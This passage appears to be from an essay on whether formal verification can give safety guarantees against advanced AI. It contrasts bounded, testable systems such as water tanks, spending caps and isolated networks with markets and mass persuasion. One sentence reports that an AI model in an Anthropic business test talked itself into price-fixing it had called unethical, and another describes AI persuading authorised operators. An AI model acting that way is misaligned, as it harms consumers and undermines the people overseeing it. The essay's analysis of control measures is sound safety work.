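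Dickson thought in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but that modelling and specification were harder, and that major AI help with verifying safety against serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That prediction now looks wrong for cybersecurity. AI-enabled hacking is a serious threat, and the model of a program is largely its own text, so easier proofs remove much of the work of verification.

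Dickson's point is stronger for economies and minds. An AI system can write an economic model in an afternoon, but it cannot supply more recessions to test it on. It can reduce this obstacle by designing better experiments and extracting more from old records. But progress still depends on data and on what people will let researchers try, and faster theorem proving doesn't increase either.

### What a restricted programme would protect

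A programme that kept to physical and digital systems could still prevent a great deal of harm. Verified firewalls and control software would make it harder for an AI system, or a person using one, to shut down a city's water. Secure computers would make AI models harder to steal. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

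Biology is a borderline case. Ammann suggests checking every protein that a virus's genes encode against every protein on the surface of human cells, and refusing to synthesise the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The check would be deliberately too strict, and would also block some helpful gene therapies. Laboratories can measure whether two proteins bind, so researchers could test whether this conservative bound holds. But the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that somebody might instead use a gene-editing tool to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA.

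Verifying machines would not prevent some other harms, such as price-fixing. In one of Anthropic's business tests, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical. Suppose competition would bring a product's price to 70 euros, and verified software stops AI sellers from charging more than 100. If two sellers agree on 95, they break no technical rule, and every computer works as specified. A guarantee against price-fixing would need a model of what the market would have done without the agreement.

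Political harm can happen the same way. A secure grid still responds to an authorised operator's commands, and an AI system may persuade that operator or the minister who gives the orders. Delaying dangerous commands, or requiring two people to approve them, would limit what one persuaded person could do, but neither would stop false claims from changing voters' minds.

Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that guarantees in closed domains would leave in place many of the dangers that make people want guarantees. Protecting a water system from attack is still worthwhile, but a developer should not present a verified grid controller as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

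### Bounds that somebody can test

The label "physics-dominated" is a rough guide to where guarantees can work. A better criterion is whether someone can set a usefully tight bound on the behaviour that matters and test whether the real system stays within it. The two criteria agree on the water tank and mass persuasion but disagree on several other cases.

| Claim | Mainly physical? | Bounded and testable? |
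|---|---|---|
| The tank will not overflow | Yes | Yes, by measuring the pipe and the outlet |
| An AI agent cannot spend over $1,000 a day | No | Yes, while nobody can change or bypass the payment software |
| A test network cannot reach the internet | No | Yes, although nobody tested it in Anthropic's case |
| The grid's voltage will stay within limits | Largely | Only if engineers also test the generators' settings and responses |
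| A new molecule will not poison anyone | Yes, in a broad sense | Not in general |
| Customers will not empty a bank | No | Only with a bound too loose for normal lending |
| A message will not change a million votes | No | No known useful bound |

Dalrymple's 2024 criteria are closer to this test than to a rule about physics, because they concern agreement, measurement and predictability. The test also explains why a spending cap can support a guarantee while the toxicity of a molecule usually cannot, even though molecules and cells are physical.

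An engineer can still apply the test wrongly. Before anyone knew about Rowhammer, a designer could have run ordinary memory tests and reported in good faith that cells changed only when a program wrote to them. Such tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to create. Where no physical law covers the conditions between those tested, engineers need more tests, a monitor and a safe way to stop the system.

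Bounds that people set also need retesting after each change. The tank's supply pipe stays the same width when the owner hires a new operator, but a software update can alter the settings of thousands of solar inverters overnight. The fifth step of the argument is therefore too strict where it excludes payment limits and isolated networks, and too loose where it would accept a grid based on its equations alone.
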